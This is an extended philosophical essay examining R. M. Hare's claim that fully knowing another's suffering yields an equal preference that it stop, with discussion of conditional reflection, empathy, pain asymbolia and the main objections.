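# The argument that fully representing another's suffering entails preferring that it stop

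## The argument and the terms it uses

The English moral philosopher R. M. Hare (1919–2002) argued that nobody can fully know what another person is suffering without acquiring an equally strong preference not to suffer it themselves if they were in that person's place. He combined this claim with a theory of moral language, and thought the two together showed that anyone who thinks morally, with full knowledge of the facts, must count other people's suffering as heavily as their own. He gave the complete argument in *Moral Thinking* (1981). *Peter Singer, R.M. Hare, and the Trouble With Logical Consistency* (Southan 2017) reports that most philosophers now reject the theory of moral language. It remains influential through Peter Singer, whose arguments about animals and global poverty often rely on Hare's style of reasoning.

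Hare had a test case for the argument long before he had the argument itself. He spent three and a half years as a prisoner of the Japanese army, part of that time labouring on the railway from Siam into Burma. In an unpublished paper of 1949–50, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he imagines himself as an interpreter in such a camp, trying to persuade the commander not to send sick prisoners out to work on the line. The interpreter asks the commander to picture concretely what each course of action will bring about, and does not appeal to moral intuition. The question is whether the commander, if he came to know exactly what a day on the railway is like for one sick man, must then want, to any degree, that it not happen.

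At that time Hare left the choice to the commander. Once the interpreter has shown the commander what he is choosing, Hare wrote, "it is after all his choice, not mine". Thirty years later Hare thought that full knowledge of what he was choosing would already have given the commander a new preference.

A preference is a disposition to choose one outcome over another, and it has a direction (for or against) and a strength. Hare uses "suffering" more narrowly than "pain". People can be indifferent to a slight pain, or to a worse one after a lobotomy, but suffering includes the sufferer's desire to escape it, even if other desires outweigh that one. In *Pain and Evil*, Hare (1964) asked whether someone could give a pain his full attention and still not dislike it in itself. He set aside people who dislike their pain but accept it for the sake of something else, such as the purging of sin. By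 this definition of suffering, anyone who knows that the prisoner is suffering also knows that the prisoner has a preference, so the argument has to explain only how another person comes to share that preference.

### Universal prescriptivism

Hare called moral judgements universal prescriptions, and philosophers call his theory universal prescriptivism. A prescription is what an imperative expresses. In his first book, *The Language of Morals* (1952), Hare held that nobody can sincerely assent to a command addressed to himself without carrying it out when the time comes, if he is able to. He concluded that sincerely accepting a prescription means having the matching desire. Rønnow-Rasmussen (1993), in *Logic, Facts and Representation*, contrasts statements of fact, which express a speaker's beliefs, with prescriptions, which express a speaker's desires. For Hare, an "ought" judgement entails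 an imperative, so a person who sincerely thinks that the sick ought to stay in camp wants them to stay there.

Many people seem to think they ought to do something but have no intention of doing it. Hare replied that such people are either psychologically incapable of acting or are using "ought" in a weakened sense. In the memoir *Richard Mervyn Hare*, Price (2004), a philosopher who knew Hare, recalls an example that came close to troubling him: "He ought to have got home by now" does not entail that he has got home. If "ought" does not entail a fact here, it may likewise not entail a command when used about actions.

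The "universal" half of the theory is universalizability, the requirement that a moral judgement about one case must hold for every case with the same general features, whoever fills each role. If Ann thinks that Fred ought to give money to Oxfam, she must also think that she ought to give it if she were in exactly Fred's circumstances, with his desires and beliefs. The rule can be as detailed as anyone likes, so long as it names no individual. In *Freedom and Reason*, Hare (1963) insisted that universalizability is a point of logic from which nothing of moral substance follows. Even a cruel rule can be universal, so any moral substance has to come from what people are prepared to prescribe, and therefore from what they want.

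### The creditor and the debtor

*Freedom and Reason* applies universalizability and prescriptivity together in an example that critics have discussed ever since. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors imprison debtors who do not pay. B would like to imprison A. Hare can find no fault in B's logic if B simply resolves to do it, but a difficulty arises if B says that he *ought* to. Universalizability then requires him to accept that any creditor in his position ought to do the same, and therefore that C ought to imprison B. Because "ought" is prescriptive, accepting this means accepting the imperative "Let C put me into prison". B does not want to go to prison, so he must give up the judgement that he ought to imprison A.

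The argument does not require C. Hare says that B need only consider a hypothetical case in which he is the debtor, so the argument also works for a creditor who owes nobody anything.

Hare compared the method to Karl Popper's account of science, in which researchers propose hypotheses and try to refute them. But in Hare's method, as Rønnow-Rasmussen points out, the thinker's own desires do the refuting, rather than observations. This is a weakness, since B gives up his judgement only because he happens to dislike the prospect of prison. Even then, it follows only that he can no longer say he ought to imprison A, not that he thinks he ought not to. He may make no moral judgement on the matter, as an amoralist would, and lock A up anyway.

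A different creditor might be so attached to the ideal of treating debtors harshly that he would sincerely accept prison for himself. Hare called such a person a fanatic. In "Toleration and Fanaticism", a chapter of *Freedom and Reason*, Hare (1963) had a liberal argue against a committed fascist to show the limits of moral reasoning. He conceded that a Nazi with sufficiently eccentric desires might hold moral opinions "against which argument would be impossible".

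### The argument in four premises

The fifth chapter of *Moral Thinking* contains the claim with which Hare meant to close this gap. He no longer wanted to rely on the lucky fact that most creditors would hate prison. Anyone who fully knows how much the debtor hates it, he now argued, thereby acquires an equal preference against prison for the case in which he is that debtor. With an observer and a sufferer in place of the creditor and the debtor, the argument runs:

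1. To know another's suffering fully, the observer must represent what it is like to be the sufferer, including the sufferer's preferences.
2. An observer who represents the suffering as happening to himself thereby has a preference against it, for that case, equal in strength to the sufferer's.
3. A moral judgement about the actual case also covers the case with the roles reversed.
4. So an observer who judges morally must weigh the acquired preference together with his own.

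The words "including the sufferer's preferences" mean that a commander must imagine a day on the railway as the sick man lives it. A tough commander therefore can't reply that such a day would not bother *him*. *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?* (Rabinowicz 2009) says that this kind of imagining covers the other person's body, character, beliefs, emotions and desires, as well as his outward circumstances.

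Premise 2 is the new one, and the philosopher Allan Gibbard later named it the principle of conditional reflection. It links two similar statements. The first is a prediction that if I were in that situation, I would prefer, with a certain strength, that the thing not happen. The second is a report that I now prefer, with that same strength, that the thing not happen if I am in that situation. Hare held that the second must be true of anyone who knows the first and knows what being in the situation would be like, and he thought this followed from the concepts involved. Philosophers call the preference in the second statement a conditional preference. The name can mislead, because the observer actually has the preference now and only the situation it concerns is imaginary.

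Premise 3 is universalizability again. Hare illustrated the weighing in premise 4 with a minor dispute. A motorist wants to park where someone has left a bicycle, and the cyclist would mildly prefer that nobody move it. Once the motorist fully knows this, he has two preferences of his own, one for moving the bicycle and one against moving it in the case where he is the cyclist. Hare says the motorist should decide as he would if both the car and the bicycle were his, and act on the stronger preference. Here that means moving the bicycle, even though the cyclist's preference has been given its full weight.

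Rabinowicz imagines a teacher who would like to cycle to the office on a fine day, with strength 4, while two students waiting there would rather he drove, with strengths 3 and 2. Adding these up gives 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, so he ought to drive according to preference utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that best satisfies everybody's preferences, weighted by strength. Hare believed that a well-informed moral thinker would reach the same conclusion by imagining each position in turn. He largely assumed that the strengths of different people's preferences can be measured on one scale, which many would dispute. Rabinowicz also worries that the teacher's own preference and the two he forms by imagining the students' positions may not conflict, because they concern three different situations.

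### Three conclusions

"He wants the suffering to stop" could describe any of three possible results of the commander's new knowledge.

| Result | In the commander's case | For whom Hare claims it |
|---|---|---|
| A preference about the observer's own hypothetical case | "If I were that prisoner, let me not be sent out." | Everyone who fully knows the suffering |
| A moral judgement about the actual sufferer | "I ought not to send him out." | Only those who make moral judgements, and only if the preferences against sending him weigh more |
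| A direct wish that the actual sufferer's pain stop | "Let his pain stop." | Nobody, on the strength of knowledge alone |

A commander could have the preference about his own case at full strength and still send the man out, with no inconsistency so far. He is not the prisoner, and the order does nothing to him in the imagined case where he is. The pressure on him comes from trying to judge the order right. If he concludes instead that he ought not to give it, then on Hare's theory of "ought" he does have a preference about the actual man, since accepting that judgement sincerely means wanting not to send him. But he reaches this preference by a weighing that also counts his own interests, and he could have it without feeling any pity. A guard, by contrast, might feel sorry for the prisoner and want him spared without making any moral judgement. Hare's premises do not show that full knowledge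 would produce that response in anyone.

So the claim that everyone who fully represents another's suffering must prefer that it stop is faithful to Hare's view only in the sense given in the table's top row.

### Vivid knowledge and the Humean view

Other philosophers used vivid knowledge in a full-information test, which counts a desire as rational only if it would survive full and vivid awareness of the relevant facts. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, gave an early version when he explained a person's good by what that person would desire if he foresaw the outcomes accurately and imagined them adequately. In its discussion of "good", *Sidgwick and Contemporary Utilitarianism* (Nakano-Okuno, 2011) separates what a person desires from what is desirable. In 1979 the American philosopher Richard Brandt turned the idea of a full-information test into a procedure he called cognitive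 psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly confronts their desires with the relevant information.

Hare adopted Brandt's test and illustrated the idea behind it with an example about coffee. Someone in Egypt accepts an offer of coffee without knowing that it will be Turkish coffee, which he will dislike. He understood the question but did not know what he was choosing. A commander who signs a work order from a list of numbers is in much the same position, with far more at stake.

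However, the test leaves open which facts are relevant. Rønnow-Rasmussen reads Hare as giving a causal answer, similar to Brandt's, on which a fact is relevant to a person's decision if knowing it would affect that person's preferences. By that standard, the prisoner's suffering is relevant only if knowing about it would change the commander's preferences. A commander whose preferences it did not change would pass the test and keep his plans. Premise 2 rules out such a commander because, if Hare is right, full knowledge of the prisoner's preferences always changes the commander's own, at least for the imagined case.

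In premise 2, Hare goes from knowledge of what the prisoner prefers to a preference in the commander, which is a bold step for a philosopher so close to David Hume. On the Humean view, a belief leads to action only with the help of a desire, and reason cannot condemn a desire unless it is a means to something else. Hume thought it was not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. Hare accepted much of this. He thought that a person can sincerely assent to a statement of fact without having any desire, and he insisted throughout his career that no "ought" follows from an "is".

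Hare's standard defence was that anyone can escape the constraints of morality by declining to make moral judgements, so no "ought" follows from the facts by themselves. This is a fair answer for moral judgements, but it does not help with the conditional preference, which he attributes to the amoralist as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies a danger here of deriving a kind of imperative from an indicative. Hare replied that the word "I" is itself partly prescriptive. To think of the prisoner in the imagined case as oneself is already to side with what he wants, so the preference is part of the supposition and does not have to be derived from a bare fact.

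## What it means to represent suffering fully

Hare's first two premises are about an observer who knows another person's suffering *fully*, and their plausibility depends on how much that word demands. Take a man in a hospital bed with a kidney stone. Several people could claim to know what he is going through. In roughly rising order of demand, such a person might:

1. Know that he is suffering. A receptionist who has read his admission form knows this much.
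2. Predict all that he will do and say. An experienced urologist expects him to be unable to lie still, and can guess when he will ask for another injection.
3. Imagine being in his circumstances. His sister pictures herself in the bed with a stone, but with her own high tolerance of pain and her own trust in doctors.
4. Imagine being him. She now supposes that she has his low tolerance and his terror of hospitals as well.
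5. Feel something similar. Her own side begins to ache, and she is frightened.
6. Undergo the same state. She has a stone of her own, and her pain and fear match his in kind and strength.

The urologist has a predictive representation, a model accurate enough to describe and forecast another's states and behaviour, whether or not the person who has it feels anything. The sister is aiming at an experiential representation, which means grasping what her brother's state is like by imagining or undergoing something that resembles it. These two kinds are only roughly ordered, since people can catch fear from someone's face without knowing what that person is afraid of. Undergoing "the same state" can only mean undergoing a state of the same kind, because the pain from her stone is hers, not her brother's. Atiq, in *Knowledge by Acquaintance & Impartial Virtue*, thinks that direct awareness of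 suffering is a form of knowledge, but accepts that nobody can be directly aware of another person's suffering.

Hare requires at least imagining that one *is* the other person. Rønnow-Rasmussen reports that the philosopher C. C. W. Taylor distinguished this in 1965 from imagining what one would feel oneself in that person's situation. Hare did not think that imagining was a way of finding anything out, and he called imagination "a very common source of error". The sister has to learn about her brother's state from what he says, how he behaves and how alike their bodies are before she can represent correctly what it is like for him. So someone could have all the evidence about another person's state and still not have represented it.

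### Hume on ideas that become feelings

David Hume used the word "sympathy" for the process by which knowledge of another's feeling turns into the feeling. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he divided the contents of the mind into impressions, which include sensations and emotions, and ideas, which are copies of impressions and differ from them only in force and liveliness. When the sister sees her brother grimace, she infers that he is in pain and forms an idea of his pain. Her sense of herself is always vivid, and some of that vividness passes to the idea. This happens more easily if the other person resembles her, is close by or belongs to her family. If the idea becomes lively enough, it turns into an impression, and she feels something like what he feels.

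Jefferson (2019), in *The Moral Significance of Empathy*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, points out that for Hume, knowing what another person feels comes first and produces the matching feeling. Some later philosophers reverse this order, holding that people first feel what another person feels and then infer the other's state from their own.

Hume's account helps Hare because it treats the difference between knowing and feeling as one of degree. But the account is causal. The idea of a brother's pain may become a feeling while an equally accurate idea of a stranger's pain stays faint. Hare's camp commander, who sees little of himself in his prisoners, might have a correct idea of a day on the railway that never becomes a feeling. On Hume's principles, this lack of feeling would reflect the commander's psychology and involve no mistake in logic. Hare wanted a conceptual truth, so he has to say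 that the commander's idea is correct but not yet full.

### What testimony cannot teach

A thought experiment about colour gives a reason to think that a correct idea might still lack something. In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour vision. Jackson argued that when she leaves and sees a blue sky, she learns what it is like to see blue. He concluded that not all facts are physical, since she already knew all the physical ones.

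Most philosophers agree that Mary learns something, but many reject Jackson's conclusion. Some think she gains an ability, such as imagining blue, but no new fact. Others think she comes to know an old fact in a new way. Daniel Dennett denies that she learns anything, arguing that someone who knew all the physical facts could work out what blue looks like.

Kahane's *Feeling pain for the very first time* (2010) moves the question from colour to pain through Zeno, a character who has never felt pain. Like our urologist, Zeno could have excellent predictive representations of people with kidney stones, but he would not know what their pain is like.

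Jefferson extends the point to other people's feelings in general, claiming that empathy is the only way to know what another person's feeling is like. The sister can learn from testimony or inference *which* feeling her brother has, but not what it is like. Empathy is usually defined as simply feeling a state similar to another person's, but Jefferson's definition is stricter. The sister must have a feeling of the same type and about the same intensity as her brother's, attend to how it feels, and have good grounds for thinking that he is feeling something "like this".

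Jefferson starts from the common view that nobody can know what a state is like without having experienced that sort of state. He thinks the best explanation is that such knowledge uses phenomenal concepts, which a person can use only while having the experience in question, or while vividly remembering or accurately imagining it. To think of sadness in this way is to have some sadness present and to think "like this". Thinking of another person's feeling in this way is what Jefferson means by empathy, so nobody can know what the feeling is like without empathizing. Descriptions can help, but only by stirring up a feeling that the listener is able to have. A person who can't call up the feeling of a crushing weight learns nothing from hearing depression compared to carrying a ton of bricks.

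The last step depends on the strict definition, as Jefferson admits, and anyone who uses "empathy" differently can take the claim to be about experiential understanding instead. His everyday evidence is weaker. He once listened to a depressed friend for an hour and understood what the friend was feeling, but felt detached. Later that day he suddenly remembered feeling much the same himself, and thought he hadn't understood until then. A sceptic could say he just felt more strongly about something he already knew.

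Jefferson answers by separating knowledge a person is attending to from knowledge the person could call up if prompted. A urologist who had a stone twenty years ago could, with some effort, remember it, so he has the second kind of knowledge about his patient. If he reads the patient's scan without remembering anything, he lacks the first kind. Rønnow-Rasmussen treats Hare's argument similarly, preferring the term "representations" to "beliefs" because people still have beliefs when they aren't thinking about them. This makes full representation easier to lose than ordinary knowledge. A commander might represent a prisoner's day vividly at nine o'clock and be thinking about railway sleepers by ten, without having forgotten any facts. Hare would need to explain why the preference that the suffering stop should outlast the effort of imagining it.

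### Pain that nobody minds

The sister has to represent both the pain and the desire to escape it, because suffering in Hare's sense includes both. Some lobotomy patients feel pain but lack that desire.

Goldstick (2023), in *Can a Thought's Whole Subject-Matter Be Itself?*, cites a 1948 report by C. D. Hawkes and Nicholas Gotten about ten dying patients whose surgeons had cut connections in the front of the brain to treat intractable pain. When asked afterwards, all ten said that they noticed some pain when they thought about it, but were indifferent to it. Philosophers often call cases in which people report pain but do not mind it pain asymbolia. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics' *Pain for Ethicists*, the scientific literature contains numerous such reports, with various causes.

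Another well-known example is less convincing. The anaesthesiologist Henry Beecher studied American soldiers wounded at Anzio in the Second World War, and philosophers sometimes describe them as men who did not mind their pain because their wounds might get them sent home. But Beecher reported that a very high percentage said their wounds caused them no pain, or so little that they wanted no medication. The same men complained loudly when someone drew blood clumsily. That their wounds did not hurt much is a simpler explanation than that the men felt pain and didn't care.

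Goldstick doubts that anything deserves the name "pain" if nobody minds it. If that is right, Hare's distinction between pain and suffering needs new labels, since every pain would already include a desire for relief. This doesn't affect the argument, because the observer has to represent both a sensation and a dislike of it, whichever labels we use.

Dislike can also occur without the sensation of pain. Jefferson describes a patient with damage to a part of the brain that processes touch. The patient reported a "clearly unpleasant" feeling somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder and wanted to avoid it, but could not say what it was like, exactly where it was or how strong it was. Jefferson takes this as evidence that dislike has a feel of its own. In *Pain, dislike and experience*, Kahane (2009) argued that pain can be bad because of how it feels even if undisliked pain is not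 bad. Building on Kahane's work, Jefferson says that suffering is a sensation combined with a felt dislike, and that it is bad because of how the combination feels.

Now suppose that the man with the kidney stone has had a lobotomy and is indifferent to the pain. If his sister imagines the worst pain of her life and imagines hating it, she misrepresents his state. If she imagines his state correctly, she imagines a strong sensation that does not bother him. By Hare's second premise, she then acquires no preference against it, because he has none for her to match. This is the right result for Hare, but it also shows that a person could represent the sensation in every detail without coming to wish that it stop. Whether an observer forms that wish depends on how she represents the sufferer's dislike of the sensation.

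This is difficult because not all dislikes are felt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people have many desires that show only in how they think or act. If one person feels like doing something but doesn't do it, and another does it without any feeling beforehand, it may be impossible to say whose preference was stronger. This is mostly not a problem with a kidney stone, because the desire to be rid of it is felt about as strongly as any desire. But the sick prisoner may not be thinking at all about his wish to get home to his family while he is carrying rails, although he would choose going home over almost anything.

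### People born unable to feel pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare genetic condition, have never been able to feel physical pain, so they come close to being real Zenos. Nicolas Danziger, a neurologist at the Pitié-Salpêtrière Hospital in Paris, and his colleagues tested how they perceive pain in others.

*Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), the first of the two studies, compared the patients with a control group on three tasks. Both groups rated the pain in situations described to them in words and judged pain from facial expressions. They also watched video clips of injuries in which nobody could be seen or heard reacting, and rated how much pain each injury would cause. The patients' ratings of the described situations did not differ from the controls', and they were about equally inclined to read pain in faces. But their ratings of the clips were significantly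 lower and more variable, and they had weaker aversive emotional reactions to them. Among the patients, but not the controls, those who scored higher on emotional empathy also judged the pain to be greater.

In the second study, thirteen patients and thirteen healthy controls watched videos of injuries and of faces in pain while in a brain scanner (Jarrett 2009, *The empathic powers of those who can’t feel pain*). The anterior insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, two regions that researchers associate with pain, responded in both groups. Danziger told Science News (*I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine*) that his team had expected "a huge difference between the two groups". Many researchers had thought that people understand another's pain through a kind of simulation in their own pain circuits, which would be difficult for someone whose circuits had never registered pain.

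More activity in these regions went with more bodily arousal in the controls but not in the patients. Empathy scores predicted activity in midline brain areas involved in taking another person's perspective, but only in the patients. Danziger thinks the patients have to work at empathizing, perhaps by relating the injury they see to emotional pain they have felt themselves.

This leaves open whether people can represent pain fully without ever having felt it. The 2006 study concluded that normal experience of pain is not strictly necessary for perceiving others' pain or feeling empathy for it, but that people without such experience may greatly underestimate others' pain when emotional cues are missing. *The Anatomy of Suffering*, a review of the links between felt and empathic pain, emphasizes the deficit more and describes the responses of people with the condition as blunted.

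Neither study settles the question about Zeno. A correct rating shows that a patient can place another's pain on a scale. This is predictive representation, and someone could learn it from a lifetime of hearing people complain. The brain scans are not much better evidence of experience, because activity in the insula and the cingulate does not show that a person is feeling anything like pain. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) describes a patient who was still emotionally aware of pain despite damage to both of those regions and the amygdala. So the dislike of pain cannot depend on those regions alone.

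The patients also have some relevant experience. They have never felt a kidney stone, but they know grief, fear and rejection. If suffering consists of a sensation and a felt dislike, they know the dislike well even though they lack the sensation. They may therefore be able to represent how much another person wants the pain to stop, which matters most to Hare, while having little idea of what the pain is like. A real test of whether acquaintance is necessary would need someone who has never disliked any experience, and such a person is hard to imagine.

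### Is premise 2 true by definition?

Hare later explained how much he meant by "fully" in his replies in *Hare and Critics* (1988), a collection of essays about his book *Moral Thinking*. He wrote that someone who does not feel a preference as intensely as the person in the situation feels it could only say "I have not fully represented his situation to myself". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the remark to show that Hare was overlooking unfelt preferences, but the remark also creates a dilemma for his argument.

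If the remark is a definition, premise 2 has no counterexamples, because anyone who lacks the matching preference has by definition failed to represent the suffering fully, however much they know. But we can then conclude very little about ordinary people from the premise. The sister at the bedside loves her brother and is doing her best, but she does not feel his preference at anything like full strength. If his desire for relief has strength 8 and what she feels reaches 3, she has not met the standard, and premise 2 does not apply to her. The commander can also ask why he should have to meet that standard. He knows that the men are suffering and can predict which of them will die, and he may think he needs no other knowledge to decide. Hare's wording leaves room for this question, since he called the link between knowledge and preference a conceptual truth in the sense of "know" that "moral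 thinking demands". The definition is no argument against someone who doubts that morality demands so much.

If the remark is not a definition, "fully" must mean something we can check without first asking what the observer prefers. It might mean perfect prediction, for instance, or knowing what the state is like in Jefferson's sense. Premise 2 would then be a claim about people who have such knowledge, and it would need an argument beyond the meaning of "fully". The claim could be false, and people who seem to understand suffering perfectly well and enjoy causing it look like evidence against it.

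Hare's best reply is that the definition is not arbitrary, because a representation of suffering that leaves out how awful it is leaves out part of the fact. Mitchell, in *Can Evaluativism about Unpleasant Pains meet the Normative Condition?*, treats it as a plain fact about experience that normal pains are unpleasant, and as arguably a fact that they are bad for the people who have them. An account of a kidney stone that leaves out its awfulness is incomplete, just as a map that leaves out a river is incomplete whatever its user wants. Kahane argues that someone who feels pain for the first time gains new normative knowledge, or knowledge about what there is reason to do.

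Hare can use phenomenal concepts to answer the objection that an observer could represent awfulness without feeling any, just as a map can show a river without being wet. If a person can think of a feeling as "like this" only while having some of it, then representing a felt dislike requires having one. Atiq reaches an even stronger conclusion by a different argument. He defines suffering as conscious pain together with felt aversion to it, and argues that anyone directly acquainted with what another's suffering feels like would necessarily be motivated to relieve it. Since no one can have that direct acquaintance, he thinks the distress people feel when they empathize is the closest they can get.

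The reply makes the definition much more reasonable, but it relies on disputed views about what Mary learns. If she gains only an ability, then Zeno and the unfeeling urologist lack only an ability, not a fact. Jefferson has to reject that view. He and Atiq agree that the unfeeling observer is missing something, but Jefferson thinks it is knowledge of a truth, while Atiq thinks it is direct contact with the experience, which is different from knowing any truth about it.

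The strength of the preference is a further difficulty. Jefferson requires a feeling about as intense as the sufferer's. Few people could summon that for a kidney stone, and fewer for a day on the railway. Hare's account could allow the sister to correct for a weaker feeling. If she feels an aversion of strength 3, but her brother tells her that it is the worst pain of his life, she could count it as 8. Jefferson allows that testimony could in principle teach someone how bad a state is without teaching them what it is like. But if she can learn the right figure from testimony, it is unclear what her own feeling contributes.

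Hare might do better to drop the word "feel". A preference is a disposition to choose, and the sister can have one of strength 8 about the case in which she is her brother, even if she feels no pain that strong. So could the urologist. Premise 2 would then apply to ordinary people, and would be the claim that knowing how much the man wants the pain to stop is enough to make them choose accordingly for the case in which they are him.

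## From knowing another's suffering to a matching preference about one's own case

In *Moral Thinking*, Hare stated premise 2 as the claim that nobody can know what others suffer without "having equal motivations with regard to what should happen to me" in their places. Gibbard restated this in 1988 as conditional reflection. In Rabinowicz's wording, if I fully know what I would prefer in a hypothetical case, I must have a preference about that case with the same direction and strength. *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking* (Daskal 2019) quotes Hare as approving of the restatement and saying that Gibbard, "unlike many writers, gets me right".

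People commonly have preferences now about hypothetical cases. A healthy woman may sign instructions for her doctors in case she ever falls into a coma. She is choosing now for a case that may never arise, rather than predicting what she would want in the coma, when she would want nothing.

A conditional preference need not match the observer's own tastes. Rønnow-Rasmussen describes someone who utterly dislikes opera but represents to himself the position of a person who longs to hear *Rigoletto*. He still has no wish to hear it in his own position, but by Hare's principle he now wants *Rigoletto* to be played if he is in the other person's position, and wants this as strongly as the opera lover does.

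Lebon, in *Hare and Moral Thinking*, doubts that this should be called a preference, because ordinary preferences influence what people do and this one would do so only if their circumstances changed. He compares it to his own preference that, if he were a Russian, American foreign policy should suffer setbacks. The woman with the form can answer this objection, since her preference has already led her to sign it. But nobody can sign a form for the case in which he is somebody else. The conditional preference that Hare needs makes a difference only when the person who has it tries to make a moral judgement, so it is hard for others to check whether anyone has it.

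### The dentist and the word "I"

Hare begins his support for the principle with the example of a woman who has a dentist's appointment tomorrow and expects the drilling to hurt. In his view, part of thinking of tomorrow's patient as herself is being averse, today, to the pain she believes the patient will feel. The aversion is not a separate step that follows once she has established that the patient will be her.

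Hare next moves from tomorrow's appointment to a hypothetical one. When she supposes that she is some other patient, with that patient's fear of the drill, she is again thinking of someone as herself, so Hare expects her to feel the same aversion. The example is less persuasive here because, although dreading a real appointment is familiar, few people have noticed themselves dreading an appointment they would have if they were someone else.

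Hare explained both cases by claiming that the word "I" is partly prescriptive. It is partly descriptive too, because people use it of someone with a particular brain, memories and personality. But a speaker who calls someone "I" also expresses much more concern for satisfying that person's preferences than other people's. To recognise that a certain person would be me is therefore already to prescribe that, other things being equal, he should get what he wants.

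The phrase "other things being equal" is important because conditional reflection gives the observer the sufferer's preference at full strength, but the observer's other preferences can still outweigh it. Coetzee (1992), in *Form and Substance in R.M. Hare's Utilitarianism*, considers the dentist's side of the example. The patient wants the drilling to stop at once, so by Hare's principle the dentist now wants it to stop in the case where he is the patient. But he may want more strongly that his own dentist carry on in that case, because otherwise he would have toothache later.

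Hare also relies on the claim about "I" to deny that he goes from fact to value. If the claim is right, "I would want the drilling to stop if I were him" is not a purely factual statement. He treated "good" similarly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. To call something a good knife is to recommend it, and among people who agree about knives it also conveys that the knife is sharp. Someone who hears that it is a good knife and picks it has not derived a recommendation from a bare fact, because calling it good already recommended it. Similarly, Hare thinks that an observer who thinks of the patient as "I" already wants the drilling to stop.

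This keeps Hare consistent with Hume, but Rønnow-Rasmussen points out that representing oneself in another's place must then include being motivated as well as knowing something. A camp commander might know every fact about a sick prisoner under the description "that man" and have no preference at all. He acquires one only by supposing that the man is himself, and only if Hare is right about how "I" works.

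### Preferences that people refuse to take over

Rabinowicz objects that he would wish to cause pain if he were a sadist, but that knowing this does not make him now wish to cause pain in that hypothetical case. He does not endorse the sadistic preference because he judges it corrupt.

Lebon has a similar example, about a liberal who learns that someone is going to brainwash him into holding extreme right-wing views. Lebon sees no contradiction in the liberal wanting, now, that his future self not get the racist policies he will then want. To explain why Hare's principle nevertheless seems plausible, Lebon distinguishes between kinds of preference. Most people do not mind whether they like tea or coffee, as long as they get the one they like, so they are glad to endorse whatever taste they turn out to have. But they do care which moral and political preferences they would have.

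An example Rønnow-Rasmussen uses for another purpose illustrates the same difficulty. He is convinced that if his family were in danger he would act to save them before himself, but admits that in the moment he might want more to save himself. Suppose a father knows that he would panic in this way in a fire. He can still want now for his children to get out first, even though during the fire he would want to get out first himself.

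One way Hare dealt with unwelcome preferences was to count only preferences that pass Brandt's full-information test. The other was what he called the requirement of prudence. Coetzee illustrates it with a heroin addict who knows that he will want a shot when the dealer next calls and will later wish he had refused. This requires him to give most weight to satisfying, over time, the preferences he has at each moment about that moment. By fully imagining his later regret, he acquires a present preference not to get the shot.

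The requirement gives the right result for the addict, but only because his regret is stronger than his craving. The philosopher Ingmar Persson argued that if someone expects his future preferences to rest on a poorer grasp of the facts than he has now, it would be imprudent to let them override what he now wants for that time. Brandt's test would remove some of these preferences, but it does not help with the sadist, who may be well informed. Hare accepted that some bizarre preferences would pass the test, and thought they should count equally because they matter to the people who have them.

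Using either device to defend conditional reflection has a deeper problem. If the meaning of "I" makes an observer take over another person's preferences, it should make him take over all of them, before anyone sorts the good from the bad. A test for which acquired preferences count in moral thinking doesn't explain why he never acquired others.

Peter Sandøe, a Danish philosopher whom Rønnow-Rasmussen discusses, gives an example in which the test and the principle give different results. Some people refuse to give blood because they are afraid of catching AIDS. They would not mind if they understood how blood donation works in Denmark, but some of them will never understand it. Under the principle, an observer who imagines being such a person, with the same mistaken belief, should acquire the preference not to give blood. Brandt's test instead requires him to consider a willingness to give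 blood that the person will never have.

Hare's best answer to the sadist is probably the one that Coetzee's dentist suggests. He can say that Rabinowicz does acquire a preference that he cause pain if he were a sadist, but that his other preferences about that case easily outweigh it. People who report no such wish may be reporting only what they want on balance. This answer is consistent and would also cover the liberal and the father. But it makes the principle very hard to test, because Hare would be attributing to people a preference that they sincerely deny having and that never shows in anything they do.

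### Socrates and his friends

Philip Pettit and Michael Smith published a related objection in 1990. In their example, Socrates is deciding whether to drink the hemlock, as the Athenian court has ordered. His friends do not want him to, and together their preferences may well be stronger than his. But he believes that drinking it is the only virtuous option. He can see that if he were one of his friends, he would want the hemlock poured away. This does not move him, because he thinks that in their position he would be failing to appreciate what virtue demands.

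David McNaughton objected that an earlier version of the argument depends on an assumption Hare rejects. When Hare derives utilitarianism, he allows the thinker to use only logic and non-moral facts. Socrates cannot appeal to his conviction that the act is virtuous, because he is trying to find out whether he ought to do it.

Rønnow-Rasmussen agrees, and adds that Pettit and Smith have Socrates think in the wrong order, making up his mind before he considers his friends. On Hare's account, Socrates would have to represent his friends' positions before deciding anything, and in doing so he would acquire their preferences for the cases in which he is one of them. Those preferences would then help determine what he wants on balance.

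This seems right as a defence of Hare's method of moral reasoning. But it assumes conditional reflection, since Rønnow-Rasmussen is saying what would follow "given the truth" of the principle. McNaughton's reply does not protect the principle either. Hare thought that conditional reflection holds for anyone with full knowledge, including people who make no moral judgements, so it should also hold for a Socrates with many moral convictions. If that Socrates knows exactly what his friends want but has no matching wish for the case in which he is one of them, he is a counterexample, whatever he is allowed to appeal to later. Hare would have to say again that Socrates has the wish but that it is outweighed.

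The friends want Socrates to live, which is not a preference about their own experiences. Hare called such preferences "external". Another example is a dying man's wish to be buried in a particular place, because he will never experience its fulfilment. Hare provisionally left external preferences out of his theory, and admitted that a general account covering all preferences was "beyond my grasp at the moment".

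Mane Hajdin tried in 1990 to show that Hare's method excludes preferences about other people's lives. He imagined a man who wants other people not to have homosexual sex, even if he never finds out about it. The man's experience is the same whether this preference is satisfied or frustrated, so Hajdin concluded that an observer who imagines being him acquires no matching preference. Rønnow-Rasmussen answers that the principle requires the observer to match the man's preference, whether or not the man would feel its frustration. The principle surely does imply this, and many readers will see that as a reason to doubt it. An observer who fully understands the man would have to want, as strongly as he does, that strangers' private lives conform to his views in the hypothetical case where the observer is him.

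### When the only wish is that the agony stop

The sick prisoner's preference is much simpler. He wants his agony to stop, and most of these objections are unconvincing when that is the only preference at issue.

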